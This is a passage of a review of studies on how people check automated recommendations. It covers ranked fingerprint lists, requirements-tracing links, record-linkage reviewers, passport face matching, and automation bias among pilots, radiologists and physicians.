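The participants seem to have decided when to defer to the advice based more on how unsure they were than on how good the advice was. They had little other information, because they could no longer see the faces. A clerk who can reopen both records has a better chance of working out why the program's answer differs from their own.

In both experiments, people made their own judgement before they saw the advice, and it still influenced them. Judging first therefore does not fully protect people from influence, and it may have a drawback. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance but also led people to disregard correct advice more often.

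### The effect of rank in a list

When reviewers choose from a ranked list, as census clerks and fingerprint examiners do, the order is a kind of advice, because the program puts the most likely candidate first.

Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested its effect on 23 working fingerprint examiners in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.) The examiners received the test lists through the software they used for remote casework and did not know they were in a study. Such a design is rare, and it is valuable because people who know they are being tested may take more care.

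The researchers took 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched each against the prints of about 3,000 people. Half the searches returned 10 candidates and half returned 20. The researchers inserted the true match into some lists, placing it first, in second or third place, towards the end, or last. Most lists contained no match, as in real casework. Different examiners received the same mark with the match in different places. They had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match, so each made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

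Examiners were shown the true match in 1,832 of these comparisons. They missed it in 502 (27.4%), by excluding the print or calling the comparison inconclusive.

| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

These differences are small enough to be chance (p = 0.34), and examiners did as well with a match at the very bottom as with one at the top. But they spent longest on a matching print when it came first. Quick comparisons were more often wrong, and in these examiners were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top. The effect of position was smaller in longer comparisons.

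The data show no overall effect of position on missed matches, only one that depends on comparison time. The abstract goes further, stating that examiners "were affected by the position especially for lower comparison time", which suggests a general effect that is stronger when examiners hurry. The researchers did not control how long anyone looked, so they cannot say whether haste caused the errors. In a further experiment of about the same size, position again had no overall effect on misses (p = 0.88), and some of the more detailed results were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

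False identifications, in which an examiner declares that a wrong print matches, were very rare, but the 49 that occurred clustered in the first two places on the lists. Of these, 37 may have been misclicks, because the examiner had marked more than one print in the same list as a match, which examiners knew was impossible. The other 12 also clustered near the top.

Similarity as well as rank could explain these errors, because the program puts the prints it finds most similar at the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim answer that examiners made such errors even when the true match was further down the same list. But a very similar print could still mislead an examiner when the true match is below it. Also, once the possible slips are excluded, too few of these cases remain to show a reliable pattern.

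Another of their experiments provides better evidence. They shuffled some of the lists so that rank no longer followed similarity, and false identifications still clustered at the top. However, there were only 31 false identifications, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

The program also gives each candidate a numerical score, which seemed to matter less than rank. When the researchers stretched the scores to make some candidates look much stronger than others, the share of missed matches did not change significantly in either of two experiments. Shuffling the lists increased misses in one of the experiments, but it also roughly halved the average score shown beside the true match, so the increase could be due to the rank, the score or both.

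A census clerk working quickly through 15 candidates might therefore pass over the right record in ninth place, or settle too soon on a similar one in first. Hiding the order would remove that risk but also useful information, since the program usually puts the true match first. Dror and Wertheim do not recommend hiding it on this evidence. They would first want to know whether the ranking helps examiners more than it misleads them.

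## How accurately people judge proposed links

The reliability of an accuracy measurement depends on where the reference answers come from. In the fingerprint experiment, the researchers inserted the true matches themselves, and passport offices hold earlier photographs of the same applicant. In software engineering and record linkage, the reference answers are usually other people's judgements, so a measured error may be only a difference of opinion.

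### Tracing requirements to tests

Dekhtyar and colleagues gave 84 software engineering students at two American universities a set of proposed links for a small program that formats Java code. The students had about an hour to decide which of 17 tests corresponded to which of 32 requirements, and they could reject proposed links and add missing ones. Forty-six used a tracing tool and 38 worked on paper. Of the 544 possible pairs, 23 were true according to the reference answers, which several researchers in the group had checked link by link until they agreed.

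The researchers deliberately handed out sets of very different quality. They scored each set before and after review with *F2*, a version of the F-measure that gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Niu, Wang and Gupta, in *Gray Links in the Use of Requirements Traceability*, explain that tracing researchers prefer F2, which gives recall more weight than precision, because they assume people are better at removing wrong links than at finding missing ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, a set of links with 50% precision and 80% recall has an F2 of 71, and one with 80% precision and 50% recall has an F2 of 54. The ordinary F-measure is 62 for both. The same assumption about people underlies the language-model system in *TraceLLM* (2026).

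The table shows the students' average results, with "low" and "high" meaning below and above 50%.

| Starting set | Students | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after | F2, before and after | Change in F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% → 64% | 31% → 65% | 29 → 64 | +35.5 |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% → 53% | 72% → 61% | 51 → 58 | +6.3 |
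| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% → 61% | 29% → 53% | 40 → 51 | +11.1 |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% → 73% | 72% → 64% | 72 → 65 | −7.0 |

No student submitted exactly the 23 true links, although at least one student found each of them. Most final sets had precision and recall between 50% and 70%.

The students in the second row of the table started with the kind of list that high-recall tools produce. They discarded enough false links to raise precision by 21 points, but also enough true ones to lower recall by 11 points. Nearly half of the links they submitted were still false. Students who began with a short, precise list let in false links while looking for missing ones. Their final F2 was lower, 51 against 58, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The ordinary F-measure, calculated from the average precision and recall, is 57 for both groups. This experiment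 therefore does not settle whether a tool should propose too many links or too few.

After the task, the students rated how much effort they had put into checking the proposed links, from 0 to 5. The 14 who answered 4 or 5 finished with an average recall of 45%, compared with 65% for the 62 who gave lower ratings. Those 14 had done little except check links and had rejected many true ones. This is weak evidence that careful checking is harmful. The researchers tested eleven features of the students and their work against precision, recall and F2, and only this one had a significant effect. With that many tests, one or two significant results could be expected by chance. The ratings also came from memory, and students who found the links confusing may have remembered the checking as harder work.

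### How much the starting set mattered

Dekhtyar and colleagues were surprised that the worst starting sets led to the largest improvements. Much of this pattern would appear even if the starting set had no effect on the final score. The average final F2 was about 60. If every student had finished at that level, the four groups in the table would have changed by +32, +9, +20 and −12 points. The actual changes were +35.5, +6.3, +11.1 and −7.0.

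The pattern resembles *regression to the mean*, in which extreme measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average. Extreme values usually arise partly by chance in such cases. Here the researchers assigned the extreme values, so the pattern mainly indicates that the final sets depended little on the starting sets.

It also gives a rough test of deference to the machine. A set that started ten F2 points better would have finished ten points better if the students had accepted every proposal, and no better if they had ignored the proposals. In the group averages, ten extra points at the start corresponded to about two at the end. Individual results for 13 of the 84 students, published in Kong's *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods* (2012), show the same ratio. Even this small effect is uncertain, because Dekhtyar and colleagues describe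 it as not significant although their own table gives p = 0.035. The effect on precision was clearer, as the students who started with the best sets also submitted the most precise ones.

The students may have had a rough idea of how many links to expect. Kong's 13 students started with between 7 and 81 links and ended with between 15 and 40. Those with short lists added links, and those with long lists removed them. One student received seven proposals, six of them true, and submitted 37 links, 19 of them true. That student's recall rose from 26% to 83%, but precision fell from 86% to 51%.

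The students typically reached an F2 of about 60, but three of the 13 scored above 80. Eight of the 13 had started with an F2 above 70, and three of them improved their sets while five made them worse. Good sets tended to lose quality because they started above the level that most students could reach on their own.

Cuddeback (2010), in *Automated Requirements Traceability*, had already reported this convergence among the first 33 participants, and called the region where their results gathered a "hot spot". But the convergence doesn't show that the students were free of anchoring. A student can keep a false link because the tool proposed it, miss a true one for some other reason, and still finish at 60. Everyone in the experiment worked from proposals, so there is no unaided work to compare with, as there was in the parser experiment, where students marked some sentences from scratch.

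The setting also limits how far the results apply to professional work. The program was small and written by students. Participants had only a short introduction to tracing and earned the same extra credit however well they did. An engineer who knows the software and is accountable for the result might do better, but a real project would have far more than 544 pairs to consider.

### True links rejected and true links never opened

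Kong also ran a larger experiment, in which 44 students traced requirements to more detailed specifications. Half of the work concerned software for web archives and half concerned a control system for unmanned aircraft. Everyone working on the same software received the same list of proposed links. One list had 1,535 links, 55 of them true, and the other had 4,621, 81 of them true.

Nobody can read 4,621 proposals in an hour, so the tool recorded which ones each student opened. On average, students opened 79% of the true links and accepted 77% of those, for a final recall of 61%. They lost 21 points of recall on links they never opened and 18 on links they opened but did not accept. Their final precision was 54%.

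These averages correspond to an F2 of about 60, as in the earlier experiment, although the two lists started at only 16 and 8.

In the terms used for the hospital's clerk, the students' true acceptance rate, *a*, was 0.77. They opened 4.8 false links for every true one, so a final precision of 54% implies a false acceptance rate, *b*, of about 0.14. The break-even precision is therefore about 0.79. Reviewers like these greatly improve a list of mostly false links, but they would add more errors than they removed if more than about 79% of the links were true. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from different people and students skimmed past some false links without marking them.

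Many students made the same mistakes. In the web-archive data, at least a quarter of them rejected the same 14 true links, mostly because the linked texts were only loosely related. In the aircraft data, more than half never opened the same 12 true links. Most of these were far down the list and belonged to requirements that other specifications fully covered. A student who has found a good answer has little reason to keep reading, so a second student would often stop before the same links.

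### Knowing what the links are for

Whether a piece of code corresponds to a requirement can depend on the reviewer's task. To test this, Niu and colleagues gave 90 undergraduates the same requirement from iTrust, a medical-records program, and a ranked list of Java methods (short, named pieces of code) that might implement it. One group of 30 only had to find the right methods. Another also had to change how the requirement worked, and the third had to reuse its code in a different program. Students in the last two groups had to choose their links before the tool let them edit any code.

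| Purpose of the links | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the implementation | 56% | 57% | 55 |
| Changing the requirement | 62% | 71% | 62 |
| Reusing the code | 72% | 57% | 69 |

Having a definite purpose probably did help these students, at least with the one requirement that they all traced. Niu and colleagues conclude that the differences are not statistically significant and that their experiment does not support the idea that a known purpose improves accuracy. But they used a test for paired measurements, and their three groups consisted of different people. Based on their published averages and standard deviations, the gap of 14 F2 points between the top and bottom rows is nearly four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

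Students with a definite purpose also agreed with one another more. But of the 43 links that both the change group and the reuse group judged, about a fifth counted as true for one task and not for the other. Niu and colleagues call these *gray links*. The students seem to have had good reasons for judging them differently, since those who correctly completed their task edited most of the gray links that belonged to it and none that belonged only to the other task.

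A single set of reference answers would count some of these sensible choices as errors. That is less of a problem for patient records, because two records either describe the same person or do not.

### Warning reviewers about second thoughts

Judging from Kong's logs of the 13 students, people often made mistakes when they took unusually long over a link or reversed an earlier decision. In *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar describe how they tried to discourage both in 2017 by adding dismissible pop-up warnings to the tracing tool. They tested it with 14 students on the task with 23 true links.

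| Version of the tool | Students | Precision | Recall | F2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 5 | 8.3% | 77.6% | 26 | 75 minutes |
| Warnings | 9 | 15.6% | 96.0% | 33 | 82 minutes |

The researchers call the study preliminary, and it is weak evidence that the warnings helped. The two groups began at the same size, but many more students dropped out of the group without warnings, so those who remained may not have been typical. One or two unusually precise students may also have raised the average of the group with warnings. A student with 15.6% precision and 96% recall would have an F2 of 47, well above that group's average of 33.

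The case for hurrying people is also doubtful. In Kong's logs, about a quarter of decisions took at least 30 seconds, and about three quarters of those were correct. People spend longer on hard links, so a slow decision can be wrong because the link is hard rather than because the person took too long.

The scores also make it harder to claim that reviewers share a common level of accuracy. These students worked on the same program as the original 84, but they finished at 26 and 33 instead of about 60. A precision that low means they submitted well over a hundred links on average, when only 23 were true. They all started from the same set of proposals and seem to have left most of the false ones in place. They may have deferred to the machine or left the work unfinished, but Chitre and colleagues do not report enough about individual decisions to tell which.

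### Patient records

Record-linkage researchers more often measure whether reviewers agree than whether they are right. *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets* describes a review in Indiana in which two people independently checked each of at least 15,000 pairs per dataset, and another reviewer settled their disagreements. In the main patient database, reviewers compared up to 11 fields, such as names, birth date and telephone number. They saw only pairs that agreed on three to nine of these fields, because the researchers had treated the others as obvious.

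Reviewers disagreed on between 1.8% and 13.6% of the pairs. The two lowest rates were for the statewide patient database and the county health department's records. The rate for newborn screening records was 5.7%, and the highest was for links between patients and a national register of deaths.

The rate at which reviewers disagree does not directly measure how often they are wrong. If two reviewers made mistakes independently and equally often, a disagreement rate of 1.8% would mean that each was wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a rate of 13.6% would mean about 7%. But the disagreement rate leaves out cases where both reviewers make the same mistake.

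The study attributes the high rate for the death register to a lack of evidence, since that dataset had the fewest fields to compare. One reviewer may also have contributed much of it. Most reviewers disagreed with their partners on 1% to 5% of pairs, but this one did so on 59% of the death-register pairs. The study suggests that this person was pressing the wrong button or too reluctant to accept matches. Reluctance fits the other figures poorly, because the deciding reviewer called 84% of the disputed death-register pairs non-matches. If most of the disagreements had come from one person rejecting true matches, the deciding reviewer should have accepted many more of the pairs.

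The newborn records show how much the reference answers can depend on who settles disagreements between reviewers. As an experiment, the researchers reversed all the deciding reviewers' choices and scored the linkage program again. Its F-measure for newborns rose significantly, which means its results had matched the overruled reviewers' answers more often. Many of the newborns' records had placeholder names such as John Doe and few other details, so the deciding reviewer had little information either.

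In *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review* (2026), Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues drew several samples of difficult record pairs from a large public population database. Each sample contained 100 true matches and 100 true non-matches. The samples differed in how many patterns of agreement and disagreement they contained and in which fields the reviewers could see. The six researchers judged all the pairs themselves, without knowing which ones matched.

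The choice of fields mattered more for informed decisions than the variety of patterns did. The reviewers also seemed to rely on their own mental models of what a match or a non-match looks like. For example, a clerk whose idea of a match includes women who change their surname on marriage might accept a pair that another clerk would reject. The reviewers were six data linkage specialists, a small and unusual group, but the finding suggests that clerks with the same screen and instructions may still apply different rules.

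### Faces in passport applications

The passport studies have more certain reference answers, because the researchers could use photographs from the same person's earlier applications. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated a check that Australian passport staff use to detect people applying under a second name. Commercial face recognition software searched more than a million passport photographs for those most similar to the applicant's. Participants saw eight candidates and either picked the one they thought showed the applicant or said that none did. The applicant appeared in half of the lists. The adult photographs to be matched were taken nearly ten years apart on average.

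In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and compared three groups:

| Participants | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Ordinary passport staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who chose at random, saying "none" half of the time, would have been right on about 28% of the lists, so the untrained participants did better than chance. But total accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reviewer is useful, because someone who said "none" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the ordinary staff, without ever catching a fraud.

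Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide at real rates of fraud. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, so always saying "none" would be right more than 99% of the time. They chose a rate of 50% for their test because they had limited time with the staff and needed enough matches to measure. They expect performance at work to be worse, since people miss more of what they rarely see, and suggest inserting known matches into real lists to check this.

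How often reviewers find the right face also depends on the software. In a benchmark that used police photographs, the program behind these lists placed the right face among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. A reviewer who recognised the face in half of those cases would find it in about 45% of all searches. Recognition software has improved since 2015, so the right face is more likely to be on the list, but choosing it may not be any easier. White and colleagues argue that searching an enormous database makes the reviewer's task harder, because the database contains more people who look like the applicant.

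Comparing a single pair of faces is a different task, but people make many mistakes at it too, as the unaided judgements in Hua and colleagues' experiment showed. In *Passport officers' errors in face matching* (White, Kemp and Jenkins, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, which showed somebody else.

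### Experience and training

Years of practice did not make passport staff more accurate. The ordinary staff in the 2015 experiment had worked at the passport office for eight years on average and checked about 60 candidate lists a day, yet they did no better than students. Length of service was not linked to accuracy among either these staff or the specialists. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. In the 2014 study, White and colleagues also found very large differences between officers, which neither experience nor training explained.

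The specialist examiners did about 20 points better, but the reason is unclear. They had more training and spent more of their day comparing faces. They also worked alongside other specialists, and White and colleagues suggest that discussion and feedback may have taught them better methods. But people who are naturally good at the task may also have been more likely to take the job and stay in it. The size of the examiners' advantage is also uncertain because there were only seven of them.

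They did better because they made fewer false identifications. When the right face was in the list, they were as likely as anyone else to say that it was absent, but about 20 percentage points less likely to pick the wrong person. When it was not in the list, they made about 25 points fewer errors. This would suit a hospital that wants to avoid merging different patients' records, but an agency looking for fraud would also want fewer missed matches.

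Experience made no clear difference in requirements tracing either. Dekhtyar and colleagues found no significant effect of earlier tracing work, software engineering experience, year of study or confidence. All their participants were students, so the study could not test the effect of a long career. Kong compared graduate students, many of whom had worked in industry, with undergraduates. On the web-archive data, the graduates had higher precision (63% against 46%) and the undergraduates had higher recall (65% against 56%). The undergraduates accepted more links, so the groups seem to have differed more in how much evidence they required than in how well they could tell true links from false ones. On the aircraft data, the groups did not differ significantly.

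Training did not guarantee consistent reviewers in Indiana. Everyone practised on the same 200 records, and anyone who disagreed with more than 20% of the answers agreed by four experienced colleagues had to train further. The reviewer with the 59% disagreement rate had completed this programme, and had rates only slightly above average on two of the other datasets. Good results in training, or on one kind of record, may therefore not carry over to other records. White and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers by testing them on realistic examples of the work, and continuing to measure their performance afterwards.

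### The evidence on the screen

In both record-linkage studies, reviewers had more trouble when they could see fewer useful fields. Similarly, in the tracing experiment by Maro and colleagues, the content of the linked items mattered more than their context. The ten practitioners they interviewed beforehand also wanted to know which kinds of links the project allowed and how the program had produced its suggestion.

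The number of plausible alternatives also affects how hard a link is to judge. Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, note that clerks quickly resolve a record with one clear match among a few candidates, but take much longer when several candidates are plausible. They measure this with *conditional perplexity*, which starts from the program's probabilities for each candidate, assuming that one of them is right:

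perplexity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is the effective number of plausible candidates. If Catherine Marsh's record has one candidate with a probability of 98% and another with 2%, the perplexity is 1.1. If she and a twin are equally likely matches, it is 2. A hospital number or a full first name could reduce it to nearly 1.

Passport reviewers see up to eight plausible candidates, because the software fills the list with the most similar faces it can find. They also have less evidence than census clerks for telling the candidates apart. A clerk who doubts a match can look up the rest of the household, but the participants in the passport experiment had only the photographs.

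## What studies of human oversight of automated recommendations show

Most of the evidence about how people check automated recommendations comes from fields other than record linkage and requirements tracing. Pilots, radiologists, social workers and soldiers also get recommendations from a program and decide whether to act on them. Following a wrong recommendation is like accepting a false link, and rejecting a right one is like rejecting a true link. Failing to notice something the program did not flag is like missing a true link that the machine did not propose.

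### A flight aid that was usually right

The best-known experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller results for an experiment with the same design and figures.

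Eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. It gave the students no instruction on six and the wrong instruction on the other six.

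| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other figures in its column.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka and colleagues call these misses *errors of omission*. The aided students also made *errors of commission* by following 65% of the wrong prompts.

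Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, because they handled about 11 more of the ordinary events correctly and lost only about 6 through the aid's failures. The 1999 abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. If people had kept behaving in the same way, the aid would have improved overall results as long as it failed on less than about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all events as equally important, though a missed engine fire can matter more than many missed map points.

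The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, believing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong prompts made fewer errors of both kinds, but this is only a correlation among 39 people.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough evidence of one.

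Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) later reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in healthcare, aviation and other fields. They calculated that wrong advice from a clinical decision-support system raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The increase is relative, so a doctor who would be wrong in 20 of 100 cases without advice would be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice. The 6% to 11% range with which Rosbach and colleagues compared their pathologists also comes from this review. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, that range is how often clinicians dropped their own correct decision in favour of wrong advice.

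These figures are far below the 65% in the flight experiment. One likely reason is that the clinicians had already made their own decisions, whereas the students were also operating a joystick and only needed to press a button. A clerk who judges a proposed pair without first forming an opinion may be more like the students, although a clerk with no other task can pay more attention.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

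A student who followed the aid on every event would have got 88 right. Students who had the aid and could check it against the gauges averaged 88.7, so checking added almost nothing to the total.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

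People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same series of experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both:

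| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. On the hotel reviews, people did little better than chance, so they had no sound basis for overruling the machine.

The simulations in ontology matching showed the same pattern. A hospital that already has a linkage program is choosing between reviewing its proposals and accepting them as they are, so the relevant comparison is with the machine alone. People working with a machine did worse on average than the machine alone when the machine was better than they were. The usual defence of a review step, that reviewers do better with a machine's help than without it, does not address this comparison.

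An average like this is a limited guide to any particular queue. The results varied enormously between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The baseline is also demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its people or its program will do better. Overall accuracy also does not show whether a reviewer stops the most serious errors.

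The combination lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results. It gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or drawing, although that gain alone was not statistically significant. Link reviewers also decide between fixed options, accept or reject, and they make the final choice after seeing the AI's output, as people did in more than 95% of the systems. Explanations and confidence levels, which many review screens display, had no significant effect on the results.

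Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover generative AI in a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which they plan to keep updating. They had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the figures. The version of 26 October 2026 includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative |
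| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses agree, which is the strongest evidence that the shortfall was not peculiar to older systems. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis come from experiments that tested the AI alone, which is necessary to tell whether people helped the AI. The rest show only whether AI helped people. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the extracted figures may still contain some errors.

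Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. This supports an idea from the 2024 analysis, which included only three experiments of that kind. For links, the program would decide the pairs it handles better and people would decide the rest, much as the Office for National Statistics did with the census. Neither analysis shows that dividing the work caused the improvement, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

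### Doctors who received wrong advice

Results averaged over right and wrong advice hide what happens when the machine is wrong. Medical researchers have measured this directly by giving doctors advice that the researchers knew was wrong.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten mammogram (breast X-ray) readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Hall (2026) reports the published results in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

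| What the AI got wrong | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | Cancers found by the reader | 71% | 39% |
| Marked something harmless | Healthy cases the reader correctly cleared | 21% | 39% |

On their own, the readers typically found about ten of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, but with the AI they found five or six. Their eyes also stopped on slightly fewer points per second when they used it, which fits the idea that they searched less because the AI had flagged nothing.

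The AI's false marks did not cause similar harm. The readers cleared more of the healthy cases it wrongly marked when they used the AI than when they didn't, though still fewer than half. Perhaps experienced readers can examine a specific mark and dismiss it, but have no reason to look again where the AI marks nothing. However, the readers had little experience of working with AI, and there were only 14 cases of each kind.

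Gil de Avalle and colleagues argued for proposing few but reliable connections because they assumed that people notice missing items more easily than wrong ones. This result complicates their argument. The mammogram readers did worse with the AI when it left something out, but the flight students had more trouble with wrong prompts than with missing ones. Whether missing or wrong items are harder to catch seems to depend on the task, so a team designing a review queue would need to test both.

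Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

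The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and the group with altered advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the loss on the three altered cases may have been about twice as large. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. The trial had no group without advice, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how they would have done with none.

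The same limitation applies to the clearest figures on experience. They come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

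| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the program's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread most of the images. A supervisor who compared these reviewers only on correct suggestions could not have seen which of them were better at catching the program's mistakes.

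Other experiments found smaller effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided and then with two forms of AI help. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that, in what appears to be the same study, the readers followed the altered advice about a third of the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated test of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been with no advice.

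In nearly all of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a working system's would be. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong advice 30% of the time, and some of the physicians in Pakistan received it in half of their cases. People may catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rarer, as in the face-matching experiments.

There is also encouraging evidence from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports the results. The cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the model's responses, a figure that would leave out any they overlooked. They identified most of the false statements, and assessments made with the model had fewer errors overall. Many of the model's errors were of a kind that a reader can check against the patient's file,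 such as a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention. This is much like checking an extracted triple against its source passage.

### Errors caught and missed at work

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines decisions with real consequences, whereas participants in an experiment know that nobody will be hurt. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A program gives them a risk score based on the family's records. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so some families received the wrong score.

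The screeners did not know about the fault. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with those shown on the screen. They found that screeners used the scores, but were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. This held even where overriding the program required a supervisor's approval, which could easily have discouraged screeners from doing so.

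This is probably the best evidence that people can correct a machine in ordinary work. Like census clerks, but unlike many reviewers, the screeners had other evidence to weigh against a score that made no sense. They had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's history themselves.

The finding has limits. Screeners followed some of the wrong scores, and disagreeing with a wrong score does not mean they made the right decision about the child. The fault also did not affect families at random, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

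PSQH describes a hospital error in which the human checks failed. A member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, as the match for an order of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug with a similar name. A nurse then noticed that the drug name on the dispensing cabinet's screen differed from the handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but trusted the screen. The nurse's mistake is more troubling than the pharmacy's, because the nurse had already found the evidence against the link. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and hospitals are more likely to write up checks that failed than checks that worked.

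### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a literature review, found studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts. In other studies, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw the system make a mistake, even though it was performing within the expected range. A link reviewer who reacted this way would start rejecting true links.

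In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both kinds of error in a military task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw the opinion of an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough detail for participants to check the advice.

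When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also give unadjusted figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. They suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

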